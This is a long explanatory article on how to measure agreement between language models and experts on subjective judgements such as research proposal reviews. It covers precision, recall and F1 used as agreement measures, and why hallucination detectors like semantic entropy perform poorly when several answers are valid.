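# Measuring how well AI models agree with experts on judgements that have no single right answer

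## What does it mean for a model to agree with experts when no answer is the right one?

Large language models, AI systems that write text, increasingly do work that organisations used to give only to experts, such as reviewing research papers, auditing designs and assessing business plans. Developers usually evaluate a model by comparing its answers with known correct answers. This doesn't work when two competent reviewers can do their job properly and still reach different conclusions about the same document. In these cases, researchers give experts the same task and measure how closely the model's judgement agrees with theirs.

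*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the research funder La Caixa already uses language models to pick out proposals that are unlikely to succeed, with a fast human check to catch mistakes. It also cites a study of 4,000 social science proposals in which different reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. So if a model's score for a proposal differs from one reviewer's, it may be wrong, or it may be the score a second reviewer would have given.

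### A capital city, a desert animal and a research proposal

The capital of Canada is Ottawa. Someone who answers "Toronto" is wrong, and would still be wrong if everyone else said Toronto too. Ottawa is a *ground truth* in the strict sense, meaning an answer that is correct whatever any judge says and against which one can mark other answers. If a model gives Toronto, then Montreal, then Vancouver when someone repeats the question, the variation is a warning sign. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses this question to explain how some error detectors work. Such detectors might struggle where good answers vary.

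"Name a desert animal" has many right answers. Camel, scorpion and fennec fox are all correct and penguin is wrong, so there is still a ground truth, in the form of a set of answers. Two people who reply "camel" and "scorpion" don't disagree, since each would accept the other's answer. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", which has one right answer, from "Name one Spanish-speaking country", which has several. Anyone with an atlas can check an answer to either.

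Reviewers can disagree about a research proposal when there is no reference answer to settle the matter. One may think the sample is too small to support any conclusion, while another thinks it is fine for a pilot study and worries about the budget. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on how common this is. The study collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed 89,284 of them. Reviewers scored each application from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent), and on average a reviewer's score was 0.57 points from the application's mean score. The applications also tended to receive similar scores, so a single review gave little information about which were better. Depending on the funder, differences between applications accounted for only 18% to 29% of the variance in individual scores. The funders would need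 between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to bring the average score up to a conventional standard of good reliability (75%).

Careless or underqualified reviewers are unlikely to be the full explanation for this disagreement. Stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for about 3% of the variance in disagreement. Reviewers whom funders had picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than the rest, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that they would disagree less. They suggest that specialists notice more of the methodological and theoretical issues on which informed people differ. Specialists may also get the most complex applications, and the measure of disagreement cannot separate justified differences from unjustified ones.

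Some of the variation is surely unjustified, because experts also disagree with themselves. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked experts to score business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, though every other score moved by just one point. (Those percentages would fit a sample of eight scores, so I would not lean on the exact figure.)

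A *subjective judgement* is one on which competent experts can differ without any of them being mistaken. Many expert disputes don't meet this definition, so disagreement alone does not make a question subjective. Olivier Sibony, who studies variability in professional judgement, gave the standard example in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly: if two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. The patient either has the disease or does not, even if it is hard to tell.

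Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn this distinction into a statistical model of how people label data. In its basic version every item has one true label, and whatever a person writes down is that truth plus error:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that person $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ is the item's true label. The error combines the difficulty of the item ($\beta_j$), the person's lasting traits, such as a lack of medical training ($\rho_i$), and temporary lapses ($\sigma_{ijt}$). For example, a tired person might mark "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" false after marking it true the day before. In an extended version, meant for tasks such as recognising hate speech, the true label can differ from person to person. The basic version suits diagnosis and the extended one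 suits much of proposal review, although reviewers have lapses too.

### Subjective and open-ended are different things

An *open-ended task* is one whose answer a person or model composes freely instead of choosing from a fixed list. The term describes the form of the answer, whereas "subjective" describes the standard for judging it. Research on language models often treats the two as the same. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collects some 26,000 open-ended queries, which it defines as queries with many plausible answers and no single ground truth. The taxonomy of open-endedness in *WildSEEK* (2026) puts "Should I do X" in the same broad class as "How do I configure X", although configuration steps either work or don't.

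The two properties vary independently:

| | Ground truth exists | Competent experts can differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer from a fixed list** | Which of these four cities is the capital of Canada? | Rate the tone of this reply from 1 to 5. |
| **Freely composed answer** | Write a program that sorts a list of numbers. | Review this research proposal. |

A programming task can be open-ended without being subjective. Two people can write sorting programs that share hardly a line, and both will pass the same test. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI models, accepts only tasks that a program can check reliably. Its rough criterion is that if two experts each wrote a checker from the task description, any solution that passed one should pass the other. The guide rejects "Make this game more fun", which fails this criterion.

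The reverse case, subjective but not open-ended, arises when people rate things. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends using several raters for labels such as harmfulness, quality and tone, because raters will often disagree on them. One careful person or a short program is enough to check whether a software call succeeded. In *GrowLoop* (2026), a fixed panel of domain experts rated a model's conversational replies and agreed unanimously on only about half. They disagreed about style, how to read the user's emotional state, and whether the reply should have offered advice.

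GrowLoop's panel also shows that a single task can contain both settled and unsettled cases. Jain and colleagues treat objective and subjective as the ends of a spectrum, which seems right, and a proposal review includes questions from most of that spectrum. Whether the proposal includes a budget is a matter of fact. Whether the budget is reasonable is partly a matter of fact, and whether the project deserves the money is almost entirely a matter of judgement.

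### Scores, lists of points and prose

How to compare a model with an expert depends on what the expert produces. The simplest output is a label or a score, such as "reject" or 4 out of 7. Comparing two labels takes no interpretation, and well-established statistics exist for it. The best known is Cohen's *kappa*, which measures how often two judges give the same label, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. But scores omit reasons, so two reviewers can both give a proposal 4 while objecting to entirely different parts of it.

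A list of *points* records the reasons behind a judgement, which a single overall score would hide. A point is one finding, criticism or recommendation, and it is the unit that researchers count. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026), annotators judged individual claims from human and model reviews of grant proposals, rating whether each claim was valid, how far they agreed with it and how serious it was.

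Most experts write their judgements in prose when no other format is required. *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) compared model feedback on 18 student essays with feedback from 32 experienced English teachers, and responses averaged about 143 words. Two teachers agree here if they recommend the same change to the essay, regardless of how much wording they share. Counting agreement therefore requires someone to divide the prose into points and decide which points mean the same thing.

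### Precision, recall and F1 in their ordinary use

Counting agreement also requires a reference to compare answers with. The term "ground truth" has been used in remote sensing since the 1960s, where it meant measurements made on the ground as opposed to interpretations of data collected from a distance. Machine learning researchers adopted the term and used it more loosely. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground-truth dataset is a human construction. One of their examples is a widely used mushroom dataset that sorts species into edible and poisonous. Its makers prudently labelled species of *unknown* edibility as poisonous, and the dataset no longer shows which species those were. Everyone who used the data afterwards treated these labels as the truth.

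One can accept the examples and still think that some questions, such as which city is the capital of Canada, have one right answer. This is why it helps to distinguish a *reference* from the truth. A reference is the expert answer, or combination of expert answers, against which researchers score a model. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) notes that researchers often treat expert labels as ground truth, but a reference is not true just because they treat it that way.

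The usual measures come from tasks where the reference answers are close to the truth. Google's machine learning course explains them with a spam filter. Suppose 100 emails arrive and 20 are spam. The filter marks 16 emails as spam, 12 correctly and 4 wrongly, and misses the other 8 spam emails.

*Precision* is the share of the emails marked as spam that really are spam:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{12}{16} = 0.75$$

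*Recall* is the share of the real spam that the filter caught:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{12}{20} = 0.60$$

Either number is easy to inflate at the other's expense. A filter that marks all 100 emails as spam has perfect recall and is useless, with a precision of 0.20. *F1* combines the two as a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays near the lower number when the two are far apart:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

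The filter that marks everything gets an F1 of 0.33, while the ordinary average of its precision and recall is a misleadingly high 0.60.

These calculations assume that somebody knows which 20 emails are spam. If we replace the spam emails with a reviewer's list of points, the formulas still work, but they then measure agreement with that reviewer.

### One proposal, three experts and a model

In an invented example, three experts review the same research proposal, and each lists four points. A model also reviews it and lists five. Points with the same number have the same meaning.

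| Reviewer | Points raised |
|---|---|
| Expert A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Expert B | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| Expert C | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Model | 1, 2, 5, 8, 9 |

Only point 1 appears on all three experts' lists. Points 2, 3 and 5 each appear on two lists, and points 4, 6 and 7 each appear on one. If all three experts are competent and none of their points is a mistake, the lists differ because the experts gave weight to different things in the same proposal.

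The model's points 1, 2 and 5 each *match* a point that at least one expert made. Points 8 and 9 are *unmatched*. A program that only compares the lists would treat them identically, but they are unmatched for different reasons. Point 8 criticises the figures in a table that the proposal does not contain. This is a *hallucination*, meaning output that states something false or unsupported by its source, and it cannot be defended as a difference of professional opinion. Point 9 is a sensible objection that none of the three experts raised, though a fourth might have.

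Anyone evaluating the model therefore has two questions to answer. The first is whether the model has invented anything. To answer it, the evaluator checks the model's points against the proposal and the facts, and the experts' lists are mostly irrelevant. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) describes incorrectness, measured against a source, real-world facts or an instruction, as the most basic condition for a hallucination.

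The other question is whether the model judges as experts do, and answering it requires the experts' lists. *T-FIX* (2025), a benchmark covering seven specialised fields, treats alignment with expert judgement as a separate criterion because a model's explanation can be plausible and internally faithful without reflecting how an expert would reason.

A model can do well on one question and badly on the other. If it had listed five real spelling mistakes, it would have invented nothing but shown no sign of an expert's judgement. If Expert B had misremembered the proposal and complained about the same non-existent table, point 8 would have counted as a match.

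## Why do hallucination detectors fail on such judgements?

A hallucination detector is a program that estimates how likely a piece of model output is to be false or unsupported. Most detectors were designed for questions like "What is the capital of Canada?", and their methods rely on assumptions that fail when competent experts can disagree. Their results are therefore an unreliable measure of the quality of a model's proposal reviews. Depending on the assumptions it relies on, a detector may skip the judgement altogether, flag a good judgement or pass a bad one.

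### Checking claims against a source

Fact-checking programs look for false statements by splitting a text into separate claims, searching a document or the web for evidence on each one, and reporting the share that the evidence supports. This only works for claims that evidence can support or refute. *VERISCORE* (2024), which describes one such program, points out that two earlier ones, FActScore and SAFE, treated every claim as verifiable, so they could end up checking opinions and advice. A program that counts unsupported claims as errors would count the claim that a project deserves funding as an error, because no encyclopedia entry will support it.

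Newer programs avoid the problem by leaving opinions out. *VERISCORE* ignores advice, fiction and subjective opinions. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) argues more generally that a good extraction method should capture all the verifiable information in a text and leave out the rest. *ElementCheck* (2026) instructs its extraction step to return an empty string for any sentence that consists entirely of subjective statements.

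This is sensible for fact-checking, but the final score doesn't measure judgement, so a review with one correct fact and ten absurd opinions would get full marks.

### Comparing an answer with a reference answer

Another approach compares each answer with a stored reference answer and labels it a hallucination if the two differ too much. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, trained a detector on such labels. A model answered questions from standard datasets, and software rated how similar each answer was in meaning to the reference, from 0 to 1. Answers that scored below 0.5 counted as hallucinated. This is reasonable for one of their example questions, which asks where the 1948 Winter Olympics took place, because the answer is Switzerland and "Norway" is wrong.

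Suppose the reference is instead one reviewer's main criticism of a proposal, that the sample is too small, and the model criticises the budget. A detector would probably label the model's criticism "hallucinated" because it has little meaning in common with the reference. It would probably give a second expert's criticism the same label if she had also worried about the budget.

Comparison with references has also distorted the evidence on how well detectors work. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers were wrong, and many have used ROUGE, which scores the overlap in wording between two texts. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) repeated such tests on six detectors, replacing ROUGE with a language model that judged whether each answer was correct. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random wrong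 answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The largest drop was for a detector based on perplexity, which is high when a model gave a low probability to its own words. With the model Mistral 7B on questions from Google searches, the detector's score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of about 31%. Janiak and colleagues report the drop as 45.9% because they calculated it relative to the lower score. Several detectors did slightly better with Llama, the other model. But simple measures of answer length often did as well as the sophisticated methods, which suggests that some detectors may have been doing little more than picking out answers of an unusual length.

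A language model used to grade answers can identify a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, which ROUGE often cannot. But it still marks each answer as correct or incorrect, so it doesn't help when an answer gives a different but defensible judgement.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Sampling methods need no reference answer. The evaluator asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers vary, assuming that a model without the relevant knowledge will guess and that its guesses will differ. The best-known version is *semantic entropy*. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a question about a cancer drug, "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Given identical instructions, a model sometimes names the right protein variant (KRAS G12C)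 and sometimes the wrong one (KRAS G12D).

The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten in most of their experiments.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do when the question is about the capital of France. A language model makes this decision.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups:

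$$SE = -\sum_{i} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that an answer falls into group $i$. In the simplest version, it is the share of the sampled answers in that group. If four out of five answers mean the same thing and one differs, the score is $-(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.50$.

Semantic entropy works fairly well on factual questions. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats every new wording as a new answer. Semantic entropy was also the most stable of the six detectors when Janiak and colleagues stopped relying on ROUGE.

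Now suppose that someone asks a model five times for its verdict on a research proposal:

| The five verdicts | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Five different verdicts, all defensible | ln 5 ≈ 1.61 |
| Five different verdicts, all baseless | ln 5 ≈ 1.61 |
| One defensible verdict, five times | 0 |
| One baseless verdict, five times | 0 |

The score depends only on how many different verdicts there are and how often each one occurs. Five different verdicts from five samples get the highest possible score, even if all five are defensible, so a detector that rejects high scores would reject them. The same detector would accept the baseless verdict that the model repeated five times.

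Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They designed the method for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and warn that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong. They also say they do not separate uncertainty due to limited information from uncertainty in the subject itself.

Recommendations of the method can easily leave out these caveats. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls semantic entropy "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows", on the grounds that an answer is more likely to be wrong when the samples disagree. That makes sense for diagnosing a disease, but when several treatments are reasonable, the gate could hold back good advice.

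Some sampling methods look for unusual wording instead of counting meanings. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* relies on the assumption that hallucinated content is statistically unusual compared with typical responses to similar questions. An original objection to a proposal would also look unusual, whether or not it was good.

### Variability need not imply error

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, object to the assumption behind all such methods. They imagine several models answering the question "What is a date?", to which a fruit, a calendar day and a romantic meeting are all good answers. Model C spreads its answers evenly over different meanings, and all of them are adequate. Model E spreads its answers just as evenly, but some are wrong. Semantic entropy does not distinguish the two. Model F mostly repeats one nonsensical answer, so it looks fairly certain.

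Their alternative is to check each sampled answer and report the share that are adequate. They call this the *probability of adequate answers*, or PROBAR:

$$\text{PROBAR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[\, a(x, y_n) = \text{adequate} \,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_n$ is one of the $N$ sampled answers, and $a$ is a judge, either a person or a program. The bracket equals 1 if the judge finds the answer adequate and 0 otherwise. Five defensible verdicts would score 1 and five baseless ones would score 0, however much the verdicts varied.

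Ilia and Aziz tested this on OPT, a family of older open models, with two sets of questions and a task of continuing a text by one word. In nearly every setting, PROBAR was better than semantic entropy at predicting whether the model's answer would be right. They also suggest using both scores together. When a model's answers vary a lot, the model probably covers the range of good answers well if most of them are adequate, and probably lacks the relevant knowledge if few are.

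PROBAR is hard to apply to expert judgements because it needs a judge to assess each answer. In one of the experiments, the judge could check each answer against a passage of text. Ilia and Aziz note that every new kind of task would need its own judge, that PROBAR depends heavily on the judge's quality, and that they tested only short answers. For a proposal review, the judge would have to decide whether "the sample is too small" is a defensible criticism of the proposal. That takes the same expertise as writing the review, and experts may disagree about the answer.

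A lenient judge doesn't solve the problem either. If it accepts both "fund" and "reject" as defensible for a borderline proposal, a coin toss would get a perfect PROBAR score.

### Asking the model how confident it is

A method that needs less computation is to show the model its own answer and ask for the probability that it is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models could do this with some success on trivia, arithmetic and programming tasks. They describe this as asking the model whether an answer is correct "according to accepted truth in the wider world".

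A model's stated confidence has no clear meaning when the experts themselves disagree. If a model states 70% confidence in rejecting a proposal, the number might mean that 70% of reviewers would reject it, or that the reasons for rejection are fairly strong. It's hard to see how anyone would check the second reading.

Detectors also tend to react to hedging. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detection methods flagged openly uncertain responses, such as "I am not sure but maybe...", more often than confident errors. They struggled most with errors that persisted however the researchers rephrased the question. Both tendencies would be a problem in a proposal review, because careful reviewers often hedge and a detector should catch bad arguments that are made repeatedly.

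### How much detectors lose when several answers are right

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Nakov and Panov, 2026) used matched questions to measure how much worse detectors perform on such judgements. The researchers took questions with a list of valid answers and rewrote each one in three ways. One version has a single right answer, another accepts any answer on the list ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third omits something essential, so nobody can answer it without asking for clarification. After human annotators checked every question, there were 539 of each type. Because the matched versions have similar subjects and formats, differences in a detector's performance are more likely to come from the kind of question.

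The study covered 16 methods and five models. Its main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, shows how useful a detector is for deciding which answers to throw away. The evaluator discards answers in order, starting with those that the detector rates as most uncertain, and tracks the accuracy of the rest:

$$PRR = \frac{A_{\text{detector}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

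Each $A$ is the area under the curve that plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share discarded. A detector that does no better than discarding answers at random scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. These are the results for semantic entropy and for verbalised confidence, in which the model states a probability that its answer is correct:

| Model | Semantic entropy, one right answer | Semantic entropy, several | Verbalised confidence, one right answer | Verbalised confidence, several |
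|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.427 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.338 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.572 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.764 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.855 | 0.295 |
| Average | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.611 | 0.262 |

All 16 methods scored lower on average when several answers were valid. Worse answers do not explain the drop, because GPT-4.1 was right on 94.8% of the questions with one answer and 91.8% of those with several, and the three smallest models were more accurate when several answers were valid.

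Semantic entropy's scores fell by very different amounts across models. Llama 3.3 70B alone accounts for over 60% of the total fall, while the scores for the smallest Llama model and for Qwen hardly changed. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a small model may have learned only one valid answer and keep repeating it, whereas a larger model has learned several and spreads its probability over them. If a model gives each of $N$ valid answers a probability of $1/N$, a common uncertainty score for each answer is $\ln N$, so a right answer looks more doubtful the more right answers there are.

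If this explanation is correct, a detector can get worse as the model it monitors gets better. Scores also fell in a smaller test on two more recent models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, using only methods that do not need access to the model's probabilities. One of these methods counts the distinct meanings among the sampled answers. This method's score for GPT-5.6 fell from 0.340 to −0.029, slightly worse than chance.

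The questions that needed clarification caused the opposite error. Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the highest rate was 3.5%. The models usually picked one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence, so the uncertainty scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Something similar could easily happen with "Is this a good proposal?", which leaves open what the proposal should be good for. A model that always gives the same verdict may only have settled on one unstated interpretation.

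Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found a steeper fall. In one of their examples, metformin, sulfonylureas and several other drugs are all plausible answers to the question of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. They estimated how likely each answer should be from how often the corresponding fact appears in English Wikipedia. They then tested whether detectors gave higher uncertainty scores to questions on which a model's answers were further from the estimated distribution, a test on which guessing would score 0.5.

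Tomov and colleagues found that semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91, depending on the model, on trivia questions with one answer. On questions with several answers, it scored between 0.52 and 0.59 on the first set and between 0.57 and 0.67 on the second. Detectors they trained on the models' internal activations did little better. They call the performance near-random, which fits the first set of several-answer questions better than the second.

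They also proved that a better formula could not solve the problem. A model's total uncertainty about a question splits into two parts:

$$CE(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + KL(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the model's answers and $p^*$ is the true distribution. The entropy $H(p^*)$ is the variation that even a perfect model would show. A detector should measure the divergence $KL(p^* \| p)$, which is how far the model's answers are from the truth. If only one answer is right, $H(p^*)$ is zero, so a model whose answers vary a lot must be far from the truth.

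This no longer follows when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model gives five different answers, each 20% of the time. If all five are equally good, the model matches the truth and the divergence is 0. If only one is right, the divergence is ln 5 ≈ 1.61. The distribution of answers is the same in both cases, so no calculation based on it alone can tell them apart.

The proof is stronger evidence than the near-random scores, which partly reflect a strict definition of error. A model that always answered "metformin" would be right every time, but Tomov and colleagues would count it as badly informed because it ignores the other drugs. This may be partly why Goloburda and colleagues, who only asked whether each answer was correct, found smaller falls. However, Yongjin Yang, Haneul Yoo and Hwaran Lee reported in 2025 that entropy and consistency between answers remained fairly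 robust on questions with several answers, although verbalised confidence did not.

### From several right answers to no right answer

All of these studies used factual questions. A textbook can confirm that metformin and sulfonylureas both treat type 2 diabetes, but there is no such reference for whether a particular project deserves its budget, so the scores don't apply to proposal reviews. Calculating a rejection ratio for the reviews would first require marking each verdict as right or wrong.

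The proof's reasoning does apply here, because it only requires that more than one answer be acceptable. If a proposal has five defensible verdicts, a model that gives all five may be reflecting the real range of expert opinion or may be guessing, and one cannot tell which from its answers alone. One could collect verdicts from many experts and use them in place of the true distribution. The divergence would then measure how far the model's verdicts are from the experts', which is useful to know but is not the same as hallucination.

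In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found that uncertainty predicts errors well on unambiguous questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones. Their factual question closest to a subjective one is "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" The dataset accepts both "yes", supported by the collapse of Roman institutions, and "no", supported by Islamic and Carolingian achievements. They improved the predictions by estimating whether a question was ambiguous and giving the uncertainty score less weight if it was.

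That fix is useful for factual questions. But if "yes" and "no" are both acceptable, a one-word answer to the question about the Dark Ages contains no error to predict, and it omits the reasons, which a historian would care about.

Variation can still be harmful. A model that recommends funding a proposal in the morning and rejecting it in the afternoon is a poor basis for a decision, even if both verdicts are defensible. Semantic entropy measures that instability well, but it is a mistake to treat the instability as proof that a particular verdict is false.

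*The Ground Truth about Legal Hallucinations* argues that many legal tasks, such as answering legal questions or drafting contracts, may have no single accepted ground truth. When many sources govern an issue, it is often hard to say definitively what the law is. The paper concludes that if a hallucination is defined as a departure from ground truth, measuring hallucinations reliably is practically impossible.

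This conclusion is convincing for questions such as whether a contract clause gives a client enough protection, but it is too strong for everything in a legal document. A lawyer's memo also cites cases, and whether each case exists has a single right answer.

### What detectors can still check

Most expert judgements rest on facts that detectors can check. For example, an expert might write, "The proposal recruits 24 participants, which is too few to support its conclusions." The instructions in *ElementCheck* are to remove the subjective elements from a mixed sentence like this and keep the verifiable clauses. That leaves "The proposal recruits 24 participants", which anyone with the proposal can check. If the real number is 240, the criticism fails regardless of anyone's views on sample sizes.

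*Nomad* (2026) includes a similar check for research reports. A model extracts claims that contain specific numbers, dates, names or events, skips opinions, and passes the claims on for comparison with sources. Quotations are easier to check, since a text search shows whether the quoted words appear in the document. A program can also look up whether a cited work exists. Checking whether the work supports the claim takes more effort, but the answer still depends on a text that anyone can read.

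Sampling can help here as well. When Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on biographies, they noticed that one sample might describe a person's family and the next the person's profession, without contradicting each other. So they split each biography into factual claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. The same procedure could turn a review into questions such as "How many participants will the study recruit?", which has one answer, so variation would again be a sign that the model may be hallucinating. The procedure wouldn't solve the problem for a question like "What is the proposal's main weakness?", because valid answers to it can differ.

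In the invented example with three experts and a model, this kind of check would catch the model's criticism of a table that isn't in the proposal, but it would miss bad reasoning from true facts. For example, the review "The proposal is twelve pages long, so do not fund it" would pass if the proposal had twelve pages.

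## How can precision and recall measure agreement instead of correctness?

Checking facts can show whether a model has invented something, but not whether it judges a proposal as an expert would. To measure that, researchers replace the answer key with an expert's list of points, then calculate precision, recall and F1 as they would for a spam filter. The scores then show how much the model's points overlap with the expert's, rather than how often the model is right.

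The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, makes the same distinction. Ideally, the maker of a new test compares it with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. When there isn't one, the maker can only compare the new test with another fallible test. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises makers to do the same calculation in both cases but give the result a different name. If the comparison is with a reference standard, the share of patients with the condition who test positive on the new test is its "sensitivity", the medical term for recall. If the comparison is with a fallible test, the share of patients positive on that test who also test positive on the new one is called "positive percent agreement".

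The guidance includes an example with 220 patients. The new test was positive for 44 of the 51 who had the condition, a sensitivity of 86.3%. An older, fallible test was positive for 44 patients, and the new test was positive for 40 of those, an agreement of 90.9%. The agreement is higher than the sensitivity, but it doesn't measure accuracy. The two tests gave the same result for 211 patients, but both were wrong for seven of them, and comparing the tests only with each other could not have revealed those errors.

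No test can show whether a borderline project deserves its budget, though a better test could in principle have settled which patients had the condition. An evaluator of proposal reviews can therefore often measure only agreement.

### Scoring the model against one expert

In the invented example, Expert B made points 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the model made points 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9. They have three points in common:

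$$\text{precision} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.60 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75 \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

Low precision would mean Expert B made few of the model's points. The model might have invented problems or padded its review with trivia, but it might also have noticed things Expert B overlooked. Precision doesn't distinguish between these cases, so point 8, the hallucination, lowers it as much as point 9, the sensible objection.

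Low recall would mean that the model left out most of Expert B's points. This would be a serious failing if the missing points were important, and less serious if Expert B has unusual concerns. Here, the model missed only point 6, which neither of the other experts made.

A low F1 shows that precision, recall or both are low, without showing which.

Against Expert A, who made points 1, 2, 3 and 4, the same review has a precision of 0.40, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.44. The review can have F1 scores of both 0.67 and 0.44 because F1 here measures agreement, and the model agrees more with one expert than with the other. A measure of correctness would give the review a single score. Any report of such an F1 score therefore needs to describe the reference. Which expert or combination of experts to use as the reference is a separate decision.

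Asking a third expert to rule on the unmatched points and then revising the score does not turn agreement into correctness. The FDA advises against the equivalent practice for medical tests. In its example, two tests disagreed about nine of 220 patients, and a reference standard matched the new test on eight of them. Revising the table accordingly raises the overall agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, although the new test was right about only 212 patients, or 96.4%. The revised figure is too high because nobody rechecked the cases in which the tests agreed. Such revision can never lower the score, and the FDA notes that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise it.

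### Swapping the expert and the model

Suppose we treat the model's list as the reference and score Expert B against it:

| | Model scored against Expert B | Expert B scored against the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| **Recall** | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| **F1** | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The model's precision against the expert is the expert's recall against the model, and vice versa. Two of the model's five points, 8 and 9, are not among Expert B's, and that count would be the same whether the model was wrong or Expert B missed them. In fact the model was wrong about one and Expert B missed the other, but someone would have to read the points to find that out.

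Researchers already use this symmetry to compare people. *RLIMS-P*, which describes a tool for finding information about proteins in research papers, measured how well two curators agreed on 34 abstracts. It treated one curator's annotations as the "gold standard" and gave the other an F1 score. Swapping the curators would swap precision and recall but leave F1 unchanged. Christensen, Nikolic and colleagues (2015), in *Sleep spindle alterations in patients with Parkinson's disease*, did the same for all ten pairs of five sleep experts, who had marked recordings for short bursts of brain activity called spindles.

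The symmetry holds only if each point matches at most one point on the other list. If one broad point from the model could match two of the expert's, the number of matches would depend on whose points were counted.

F1 stays the same when the two sides being compared are swapped, so it cannot show the direction of a disagreement. The FDA's guidance gives an example of two new tests, each compared with an older test on 572 patients. Test A was positive for 40 of the 59 patients for whom the older test was positive (67.8%), and for one other patient. Test B was positive for 40 out of 41 (97.6%), and for 19 others. Test A misses many of the older test's positives and Test B adds many new ones, yet both have an overall agreement of 96.5% and an F1 of 0.80. The FDA discourages test makers from reporting overall agreement alone, and the same advice makes sense for F1. A model that makes a few safe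 criticisms may get the same F1 as one that makes every criticism it can, though the two are useful to very different people.

A difference in length between two lists also limits F1. One of Christensen's sleep experts marked 282 spindles and another marked 2,135 on the same recordings. Even if the second expert had marked every spindle the first did, their F1 counted by spindle could not have exceeded 0.23. The same limit matters for language models, which can easily write long lists.

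Some evaluators may care more about one of the two measures. *Biocuration with insufficient resources and fixed timelines* (2015) points out that a tool with 90% precision and 10% recall may suit a project whose staff have little time to check results, although its F1 is only 18%. A more general formula allows for such preferences:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1 + \beta^2) \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\beta^2 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

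$F_\beta$ favours precision when $\beta$ is below 1 and recall when it is above 1. Unless $\beta$ is 1, the score can depend on which judge is treated as the reference, because swapping the two judges turns $F_\beta$ into $F_{1/\beta}$. This asymmetry is fine for measuring how useful a model is to a particular expert, but it makes less sense for measuring agreement between equals.

### F1 is an established measure of agreement

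There are four possible outcomes for any point that someone could make about a proposal:

| | Expert makes the point | Expert does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Model makes the point** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Model does not** | $c$ | $d$ |

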